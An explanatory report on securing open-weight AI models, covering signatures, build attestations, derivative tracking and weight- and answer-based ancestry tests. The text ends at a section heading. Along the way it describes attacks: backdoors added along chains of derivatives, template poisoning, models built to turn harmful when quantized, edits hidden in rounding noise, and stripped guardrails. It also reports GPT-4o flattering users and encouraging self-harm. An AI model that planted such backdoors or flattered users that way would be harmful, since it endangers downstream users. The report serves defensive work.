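# Provenance tracking, anomaly detection and adaptive guardrails as security tools for open-source AI

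## What the three tools are and what changes when weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models. Open release creates a security problem because the developer no longer controls the computers on which people run the model.

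The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, addressed that problem in April 2025. Its paper *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (Wong, 2025) recommended three technical measures: embedded provenance tracking, AI-driven anomaly detection and adaptive guardrails.

Provenance is evidence of where something came from and what people have done to it since. Wong envisions a permanent record of a model's updates, contributors and deployment settings. Cryptographic tags or a distributed ledger could secure the record. A distributed ledger is a log that many parties hold copies of, so no single party can rewrite it unnoticed. In a Hugging Face repository, such a record would let developers check contributions as they arrive. The record is better described as tamper-evident than as "immutable", Wong's term, because cryptography makes a change to a file visible but does not prevent it.

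Anomaly detection means flagging activity that departs from an expected pattern. Wong's examples are a spike in a repository's downloads and a commit (a saved change to its files) that contains malicious code. Many anomalies are harmless, so Wong adds classifiers trained on past misuse to pick out the suspicious ones.

A guardrail is a filter, usually a separate classifier, that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Wong describes an adaptive guardrail as one that changes with use, learning from outputs that it or its operators flagged earlier and adjusting its thresholds to users' behavior. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) could keep it up to date with new threats.

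The study gives each proposal one paragraph and little support. Wong cites an IBM explainer for anomaly detection and a single 2024 research paper for guardrails, but no measurement of how well any of the three tools works on a model that people have already downloaded. R Street's *Open-Source AI in America* nevertheless repeated the list in July 2025 and urged policymakers to invest in all three. Where each tool operates matters a good deal. Wong's examples put the provenance record and the anomaly detector in the repository, where people upload and download files, while a guardrail has to operate wherever the model runs.

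### Open weights and open source

Wong writes of "open-source AI", as most people do, but few well-known models meet the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for training it, which makes them open-weight rather than open source.

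Bengio and colleagues describe several arrangements between a model that nobody outside the company can access and one that is fully open. A developer may offer a chatbot, an API (a connection through which other people's software sends requests), or an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines. In all of these, the developer keeps the weights private. The main change for security comes when the developer publishes the weights, and releasing the training code and data as well makes little difference.

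Someone who has only the weights cannot check their provenance by repeating the training to see whether it produces the same weights, and must instead rely on evidence in the file or from the publisher.

### What people do to a model after downloading it

A model on Hugging Face is often a derivative, made by modifying another model. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, such as medical texts. A variant that needs less compute trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which often makes a model smaller or faster and, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes, may make it easier to share. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Pruning removes weights or whole components that contribute little. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the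 outputs of an old one, so the new model can behave like the old one without containing any of its weights. All of these can weaken a model's safety training, even when nobody intends it.

These modifications are also routine. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which models were made from which. One language model from IBM had 146 documented derivatives over five generations. Only eighteen were made directly from IBM's file, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. The other 128 were made from someone else's modified version. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with supervised fine-tuning account for 21 percent of downloads, those with continued pretraining (more of the broad initial training) for 16 percent and quantized models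 for 4 percent. Seven percent of downloads are of models modified at least twice.

Existing documentation is patchy. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted had no model card, the document meant to describe a model's making and use. Licences tended to shift from restrictive to permissive as developers built new models from existing ones, sometimes in breach of the parent model's terms. Hugging Face had no single standard marker for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* had to identify them by searching names and tags for related terms. A reliable provenance record would therefore fill a gap even if there were no attackers.

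### Who can still watch, filter or refuse

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the organisations that handle an open model between training and use. Five roles matter most here, and one organisation may fill several. Hugging Face, for instance, both stores models and runs them for customers.

| Position | What it holds after release | What it can see | What it can still do |
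|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights and training records | Public uploads and download counts, but not private use | Sign files, publish fixes or newer models, enforce a licence |
| Hosting platform | Public copies and their history | Uploads, changes and downloads | Scan, label, restrict or remove files |
| Inference service | A running copy that customers query | Accounts, requests and answers | Filter, refuse, suspend accounts |
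| Deployer | A copy inside its own product | Its own users' requests | Add filters, take reports, replace the model |
| Local user | A complete private copy | Everything on the machine | Anything, including removing filters |

A control point is a place where someone other than the user can observe, filter or refuse a request. A request to a closed model passes through several, all on machines the provider runs. The user signs in to an account, filters may check both the request and the model's answer, and the provider can keep a log. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so there is no account to suspend, no outside log, and no filter unless the user installs one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access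 to the model.

Privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model locally. A hospital can use one without patient notes leaving the building, but the same privacy prevents outsiders from monitoring how a criminal uses a local copy.

Some controls remain before a model is downloaded and after its output is shared. A hosting platform can decide what it offers for download and to whom, and a developer can require people to apply first. Wong describes such an application process for Meta's Llama, but concedes that policing the licence takes considerable resources and that bad actors can still get through. Once someone has the model, harmful output usually has to leave their private machine to do any harm. Srikumar and colleagues note, for example, that social media platforms can limit the spread of sexual images made without the subject's consent, even when nobody could block their creation.

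A developer cannot take a model back once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and in some cases encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It gave up that option when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b later that year, and people were soon downloading the model more than three million times a month.

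Bengio and colleagues consider taking a model off the hosting sites a significant barrier to casual misuse, though anyone determined can find a copy that someone else stored or reposted. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Fixes, like withdrawals, don't reach copies that people already have. The host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

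*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: the inability to rescind access, the inability to monitor use, broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The list comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which attributes many of the risks to the developer's loss of exclusive control over how people use the model. The same properties also account for much of the benefit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open models with distributing power and making safety research easier, but whether the benefits justify the risks remains in dispute.

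The loss of control becomes more serious as the models improve. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the hacking skills of closed models only four to seven months older.

### Four things that "protect" can mean

Wong expects provenance tracking to do three different jobs, which are reducing tampering, deterring malicious actors and building trust. A tool might protect someone in four distinct ways.

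A tool prevents misuse if it makes the harmful act fail, as when a filter blocks an answer before anyone reads it. To do this, it must be in the path of the request. Detecting misuse only requires that somebody finds out, perhaps after the damage, but that person must be able to see the activity or its traces. Attributing misuse means tying an output or a running model to its source, which may be a particular model, a company or an account. The evidence could be a fingerprint, which is a natural or implanted trait that identifies a model or its derivatives, or an output watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in generated content that a detector with the right key can find. Finally, a tool may show whether a file was altered. A model signature, for example, is cryptographic proof that a file has not changed since a named party signed it.

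Policy documents tend to group digital signatures and fingerprints together. Srikumar and colleagues, for example, sort fifteen measures into prevention, detection and response, and put both under prevention. But a signature prevents harm only if someone checks it and declines to load a file that fails. A fingerprint helps later, once an investigator has a suspect model to examine.

The deterrence Wong hopes for depends on attribution. A contributor who must put a verifiable name to every change has something to lose, but a record of contributions has no entry for someone who only downloads the weights.

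### Two kinds of attacker

The question of who the attacker is arises in all four senses. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harm a system's builder intends from harm its user intends. It compares a model tuned to do damage to a weapon, and a general-purpose model to a hammer, which is harmless until someone swings it at a person. Its example of a weapon is PoisonGPT, a model built to spread misinformation.

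With open-weight models, the attacker may be someone who tampers with a model that others will download, or may be the downloader. Long chains of derivative models help the tamperer. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone who modifies a model along the chain can add a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that lies dormant until a particular input triggers it. A malicious downloader doesn't need to hide anything in the model and can simply take the genuine file.

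In practice, the two cases differ in whether the user cooperates with the protection. The tamperer's victim wants it to work and will run a check if it is easy and clear, while a malicious downloader wants it to fail and has the file, the machine and as much time as needed. Casper and colleagues account for this by leaving out any safeguard that a user can trivially disable, which excludes content filters. Of Wong's three tools, only provenance appears among their five research areas.

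### A hospital and a fraudster

Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on its own computers to summarise patient records. Someone has taken a respected open-weight model, altered it so that it sometimes misstates drug doses, and uploaded it under a similar name. The hospital downloads the altered copy.

Provenance tracking could help the hospital directly. If the original developer signed its files and the hospital checks the signature, the altered copy fails the check before it reaches a patient's record. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not whether the model was any good to begin with. The developer's signature on the original also does not cover a quantized version made by a stranger. For that, the provenance record would have to include each later step, signed by someone the hospital has reason to trust.

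An anomaly detector on the hosting platform might catch the bad upload earlier and protect every other downloader too. How well it works depends largely on what it looks for. Malicious code in a repository is a specific target, but an altered weights file may contain no code, and a spike in downloads is normal for a popular new release. If the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags) is too high, the platform's staff will stop reading the alerts.

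The hospital would keep a guardrail switched on in its own system because it wants it there. AISI considers external filters useful for purposes like this, including protection against accidental harm. But a wrong dose in a well-written summary doesn't resemble the abusive or dangerous text that general filters screen for, so the hospital would probably need a check designed for prescriptions.

A fraudster who wants to write convincing messages to a bank's customers can download the genuine model. Its signature is valid, and checking it would assure the fraudster that nobody has tampered with the model. Other kinds of provenance might help an investigator afterwards, if a watermark survives in the messages or the police seize a computer and identify the model on it. AISI compares such methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it with some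 effort. Even a perfect match would identify the model, which millions of people may have downloaded, but not the person who used it.

The anomaly detector on the hosting platform records one ordinary download. The fraud begins after the file leaves the platform, which can no longer monitor its use. The fraudster deletes the guardrail or never installs it.

If the fraudster uses an inference service instead, the requests pass through the operator's computers, where a guardrail can block them and the operator can notice one account producing thousands of near-identical fake bank messages. But the fraudster doesn't have to use such a service, and Srikumar and colleagues observe that many open models run on relatively inexpensive hardware.

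## Signed records of where a model file came from

A digital signature would let the hospital check its copy of a model before loading it. Software companies have signed their programs for decades, but a shared format for AI models is recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which maintains security tools that many companies share, released version 1.0 of a free model-signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). R Street published its proposals the same month. In June, OpenSSF turned the tool's file format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing.

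### How a signature works

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, a common choice for model signatures, cryptographers consider it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The signing tool hashes each file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to change or repackage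 the model.

According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, separately signed files can get out of sync, and users would have to fetch and check many signatures. Signing a single manifest avoids both problems, and users who need only some of the files can still check just those.

The developer hashes each model file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The user's software first checks the signature on the manifest with the developer's public key. It then hashes each downloaded file and checks that every hash matches the one in the manifest.

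Changing one weight among billions changes the hash of the file that contains it, so verification fails. The mismatch shows which file differs, but not which weight changed, by how much, or whether the change matters. Saving the same weights in another format would also make verification fail. A tamperer who wrote the new hash into the manifest would invalidate its signature, and could re-sign the manifest only under a different identity.

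The user therefore has to know which identity to expect. IBM, for example, publishes the e-mail identity that should appear on the signatures of its Granite models. Josefsson (2026) complained on an open-source security mailing list that signing systems newer than PGP, an e-mail encryption standard, have "given up on solving" the distribution of public keys.

A signature also protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, small files that wrap a user's request before the model reads it. The attack works if the developer signs only the weights, but fails if the developer signs the whole release and the user's system checks all of it when the model runs. People who share open models rarely take these steps, because they treat templates as code that anyone may edit.

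### Sigstore and its public log

Companies find it hard to keep a private key secret for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to do so through a procedure described in its *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the developer uploads proof of the log entry along with the model. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

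Sigstore's log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot alter old ones undetected. Logs of this kind arrange entries in a tree by hashing pairs of entries together, then pairs of those hashes, until a single hash remains at the top. Any change to an old entry changes the top hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, about 30 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

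One organisation runs the log, but Josefsson does not consider this a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses keep copies of the log's top hash and compare them. They would notice if the operator rewrote the history or showed different versions to different people.

R Street suggested a distributed ledger, in which nobody would be in charge of the record. DevOps Digest's *AI's Impact on Data Provenance* lists this as an advantage of blockchains, the best-known kind of distributed ledger. No single operator could refuse an entry or shut the record down, but the parties must agree on every addition, which takes computing and coordination. Users of model signatures mainly need to know whether someone has changed an entry or made one in another person's name, and a log with witnesses already provides that with less computing and coordination.

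Neither system can verify whether an entry is true, and neither would include the "deployment contexts" that R Street wants in the record unless the people deploying a model reported them.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, these models carry a "Signed" badge. To check a model, a user downloads the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs OpenSSF's tool.

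OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, signs each model during upload under the uploader's account name, then checks the signature and displays the result. The uploader does not have to do anything. A signature made at upload cannot reveal changes made between training and upload, so CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible.

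Hugging Face lets contributors sign their commits with a personal key, which comes closer to the record of contributions that R Street imagined. The version-control software behind its repositories lets anyone put another person's name on a commit, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* shows using Elon Musk's name. Signed commits can get a "Verified" badge, but signing is optional. Some companies also sign their own releases. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures on all the company's Command models on Hugging Face, and IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, a feature it calls experimental.

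Not everyone who could check signatures does. Google (2023) was working to build signing and verification into the standard functions for saving and loading models, which would make the check automatic. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running models for customers still have to set up checks by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that can verify a model before it starts on a cluster of machines, but the cluster's administrators have to install the tool and choose which programs it covers.

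Very large models are slow to hash on an ordinary processor, because hashing time grows in proportion to file size and some models exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls it impractical to sign and verify such models this way at every stage of production, and proposes moving the work to the graphics processors that run the model.

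### Build attestations and bills of materials

A signature on a manifest shows who vouches for the files, but not how they were made. An attestation, which is a signed statement, can include that information. In-toto is a common format for attestations, and OpenSSF's tool already uses it for the manifest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built. According to Google, build systems that follow it produce a signed record of the build process and all its inputs.

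For a model, the inputs would include the training code, the datasets and any earlier model it started from. If a dataset later turned out to be poisoned, the developer could find every model trained on it. CoSAI would also let developers attest to a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. It is mainly useful when a company learns that a component is unsafe and needs to find out which of its systems contain it. CycloneDX and SPDX are two standard formats. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif objects that both describe a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. Signing the inventory would show who wrote it and reveal later changes, but the inventory could still be incomplete or wrong, as could a signed attestation. CoSAI proposes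 that users stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim, but this works only after someone discovers that the claim is false.

### Derivatives

Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its hashes, so the original signature no longer applies. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the derivative sign it and pass on the verified information about its parent. The resulting chain of signatures would lead back to the original developer, but it would show only what each person claimed to have done. Someone dishonest who quantized a model could name a genuine parent and sign a file with a backdoor in it.

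The obvious test is to repeat the step and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried this for quantization, which should be the easy case because it involves no training. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a format popular for running quantized models on personal computers. Two had no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything the researchers' procedure required for an exact reproduction. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but none recorded the quantizing program's settings, and only 19 of the model cards gave the program's release number.

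Those settings matter because they affect rounding. A processor can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, or in two and round twice. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same model and get files with different hashes.

Liu and Tsai then took eight quantized files whose publisher had disclosed more than most, and supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the list of which parts of the model to store at which precision. They reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another. Using the same rounding setting everywhere made almost all the results agree, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested. When they recalculated the calibration data from the publisher's own text,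 none of its 186 entries matched exactly, so publishers need to supply the original data.

The figure of zero out of 198 thus reflects poor documentation more than a technical barrier. Liu and Tsai note that anyone willing to guess the settings could reproduce at least three of the files. Accepting a near match instead of an exact one would be risky. In their tests, a tamperer could hide scattered changes to about 0.2 percent of the weights among ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit.

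Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than quantization because it requires the training data and much more computing power. Without records, researchers have to infer which model another was built from by examining its weights or its answers.

### A genuine signature on a poisoned model

If someone slips harmful examples into the training data, or an insider alters the weights before release, the developer will unknowingly sign a compromised model, and the hospital's signature check will still pass. Reading the weights would not reveal the problem, because a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights" (Google, 2025).

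CoSAI recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication. If an insider changed the model in between, the two records wouldn't match. Comparing them wouldn't detect poisoned data, however. Liu and Tsai also mention that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that becomes harmful when someone quantizes it honestly. This attack would pass even their exact reproduction test, with genuine signatures and matching hashes.

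The signature becomes useful again after someone discovers the problem. It identifies the affected files and the party that released them.

### Proof of training

A proof of training would go further than a signature by showing that particular weights resulted from the stated data, code and procedure, so users would not have to trust the developer's account.

In one approach, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and records the order of the data and any random choices. The developer publishes hashes of these records before the audit, so that nobody can change them later unnoticed. An auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. Checking the entire run takes as much computation as the original training, which for a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

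Random checks are cheaper, but the saving depends on how many segments are false. If m of N segments are false, the probability that k random checks miss all of them is roughly (1 − m/N)ᵏ. With 100 false segments out of 10,000, about 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is 3 percent of the original computing, or $3 million for a training run that cost $100 million. If only one segment is false, the auditor has to repeat 95 percent of the training for the same chance of finding it. Liu and Tsai find the same relationship for spot checks of quantized files.

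Rounding is a problem here too, because training on different chips, or even twice on the same ones, often gives slightly different weights. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, which someone cheating could exploit.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could convince anyone that the training calculation was correct without revealing the data. Checking the proof would be quick and would not require repeating the training. But generating the proof takes many times more computing than the training, so it is impractical for large models. Secure hardware requires less computing. A special processor can sign a statement of which program it ran on which inputs, although users must trust the manufacturer.

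Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the data was clean. A model honestly trained on poisoned data would pass.

### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals a company's long-lived key can sign anything in its name until the company notices and tells users to reject the key. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, as an example of a leaked key. It is a better example of tampering before signing, because the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and SolarWinds then signed the infected update itself.

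Sigstore's short-lived certificates are hardly worth stealing, so a thief would instead target the account a developer uses to prove their identity. With that account, the thief could get a real certificate and sign an altered model that would pass every check. The signing would still appear in the public log, where the account's owner could notice it. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the tool's page on the software site PyPI, advises developers to watch the log for their own names. The log offers protection only if someone is watching it, and even a prompt warning comes too late for anyone who has already installed the model.

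### How flagged models spread

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) showed how little of this record-keeping happens in practice. The researchers started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's Insights DB, a security database, had flagged by January. Some could run hidden code when a user loaded them, some contained backdoors and others performed unsafe operations while running. The researchers searched for the models' names in code on GitHub. They also looked for software packages and derivatives based on the models, and for Spaces, which are small applications hosted on Hugging Face.

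| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found in use | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged sentiment-classification model had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. It had 24 derivatives, only four of which had switched to a safer file format.

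The GitHub numbers overstate the danger somewhat. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the flagged model with the most mentions was a test file from Hugging Face itself. The researchers also examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and traced what the code did with each model's name. They found four broad patterns of use, and none included a check of the file's hash or origin. Their method picks out common patterns, so it could have missed a few developers who did check. Among 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, 553 met the researchers' criteria for a vulnerable use. About half of these relied on loading functions with no suitable safeguard, and in most of the others the developer had left an available safeguard off.

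Signatures alone would not have prevented this, since a vulnerable model can carry a valid one. Hugging Face displays scanners' warnings on the model's own page, but not on its derivatives or in other people's code that uses it. Nguyen and colleagues had to trace this reuse through several unrelated sources, including ancestry tags that model makers fill in themselves, and they believe the true spread is wider than they found. They propose security notices that software can read and pass automatically from a model to its derivatives. This would require a reliable record of each model's derivatives.

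## Identifying a model's ancestors from its weights or answers

Security notices like those Nguyen and colleagues propose can reach a flagged model's derivatives only if someone knows which models those are. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, 2024) found that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage. Some makers forget to include it, and others leave it out to avoid following the parent model's licence. Casper and colleagues add that long chains of modification make it hard to decide who is accountable for a harm.

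An investigator who has the weights of both a suspect model and a possible parent can compare them for traits left by training. If the suspect is available only through an inference service, the investigator can test whether its answers resemble the possible parent's more closely than chance would explain. A developer can also implant a fingerprint in a model before release and check for it later.

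None of these methods detects tampering. The hospital's altered copy descends from the respected model, so an ancestry test would correctly report a match.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the simplest method is to measure how far apart two models' weights are. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B and fourteen models of similar design. The three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145, and ten of the eleven derivatives were closer. The other derivative, a mathematics model called Llemma, was at 189, so no cut-off would have sorted all fourteen correctly.

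Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replaced the cut-off with a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption to be rejected if the evidence is strong enough, is that the two models are independent, meaning that each began training from its own random weights. Under this definition, a model and its fine-tuned derivative are not independent, but two models trained on identical data can be.

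The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the calculating elements inside each layer. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. Because the starting weights are random and the usual training methods treat every unit alike, all orders are equally likely. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so unit 500 in the child still resembles unit 500 in the parent. Unit 500 in a separately trained model is no more likely to resemble them than any other unit in that layer is.

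The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the hidden units of one model and measures again, many times. The shuffled copies provide a reference distribution, which shows how similar the models would look if they were unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this close under the null hypothesis:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + T)

T is the number of shuffled copies, and b is how many of them match the other model at least as well as the original order does. If the original order matches better than all 99 shuffled copies, p is 1/100.

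With this method, even the plain distance between weights identified Llemma as a relative of Llama 2. The two models' weights are far apart, but they are closer in their original order than in a random one.

Shuffling is slow because a p-value of one in a million requires about a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, so a standard formula gives the p-value. Each layer provides separate evidence, so the tester can combine the results across layers.

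Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Llama 7B. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version of their test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The related models included Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion further tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The calculation makes no assumptions about how the suspect model was trained, so a developer can rely on a low p-value without trusting the model's owner.

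### Reconstructing a family tree

A low p-value shows that two models are related, but not whether they are parent and child or siblings. Horwitz and colleagues tried to recover the whole family tree, including the direction of each link.

The method links models based on the distance between their weights. In a tree of 21 models, this distance rose with the number of links between two models, with a correlation of 0.99. The method infers the direction of each link from kurtosis, a measure of how many weights take extreme values. Broad initial training tended to increase the number of extreme weights, while fine-tuning for a narrow task tended to reduce it, so among fine-tuned relatives, the one with more extreme weights is probably the parent. An algorithm then chooses the set of links with the lowest total distance, with a penalty for links that point the wrong way.

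The researchers built test collections that each contained 105 image-recognition models in five families. They counted a link as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right. Accuracy was 94 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and between 96 and 100 percent for adapters, but fell to 83 percent when a collection mixed the two. On a deeper tree of 121 models over five generations, accuracy was 79 percent. Pruning 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, and quantizing half the models lowered it by less than one.

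They also tested the method on five public versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers had documented each version's ancestry. The method made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two were siblings.

A real repository would be harder to analyze. The researchers gave the program the number of families and the kind of training each model had received. The program also sorts models into families by raw distance, so it could put a heavily retrained model like Llemma in the wrong one. The amount of computation is another problem, since the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted make about 1.7 trillion pairs.

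### Testing a model's answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for suspect models that are offered only as online services, with their weights kept private. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a candidate parent, and records how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with control models known not to be its ancestors. The candidate counts as a parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

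Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 700,000 tests. But the low p-value shows only that the suspect behaves more like the candidate than like the control. The suspect and candidate might be unrelated medical models that learned from the same textbooks.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90 to 95 percent of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives (its recall). The test used 3,000 prompts per model, but 500 gave similar results when they were prompts on which unrelated models tend to disagree.

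Asking more questions raised recall but lowered precision, because a large enough sample makes even a slight resemblance between unrelated models statistically significant. In the example above, a gap of one percentage point with 100,000 prompts would give the same p-value as a gap of ten points with 1,000. Precision also depends on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, it dropped to 55 percent on a collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent on a more varied one.

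*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested the method and found another weakness. Many models come in a base version that continues text and a chat version that expects a conversation. The method did no better than guessing in comparisons between base models and derivatives that mostly used a chat format. When every model received plain text, it ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than Stemma's own method did.

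Stemma, their own test, uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording matter less. It asks 40 questions on which the source model consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks. A shared unusual mistake is better evidence of common ancestry than a shared correct answer, since unrelated models can both be right. The tester asks each question with the options in several orders, to rule out a model that simply tends to pick option A.

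Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. With both methods set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs, while the method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4 percent. In another experiment, the researchers changed the suspect model's system prompt or let it consult outside documents, and Stemma found 93.5 percent of related pairs.

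### Using the order of the training data

Both tests depend on comparisons with other models to decide how much resemblance is suspicious. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the random order in which a developer shuffles the training data. A language model tends to memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text, and models derived from it inherit this pattern.

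The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts passages from the training data, then checks whether it does better on passages that came later in the training order. An unrelated model may have been trained on the same passages, but its scores can match their random order only by chance. The p-value is therefore exact whatever the data contains. The correlation between order and predictability is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Some text is easier for any model to predict, and subtracting an unrelated model's scores to correct for this reduces the number of passages needed about tenfold.

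The researchers tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. The derivatives included models fine-tuned on human preferences and models made by averaging several sets of weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but about six of them. The test still worked on a version of OLMo trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, although it took 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴. Researchers can also test a service that returns only text, without probabilities.

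However, the test requires knowing the training order, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish. Developers can run the test privately, but outsiders would have to trust the result they report. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The same idea can sometimes connect a model to text when the investigator cannot query the model that wrote it. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, far more than a social media post contains. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must retrain the final part of the model several times on reshuffled data. In experiments with very small models, this second version stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1 percent as many documents as the original training used. Developers can instead build a mark into the weights that a detector can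 find in generated text, as GaussMark does.

### Implanting a fingerprint before release

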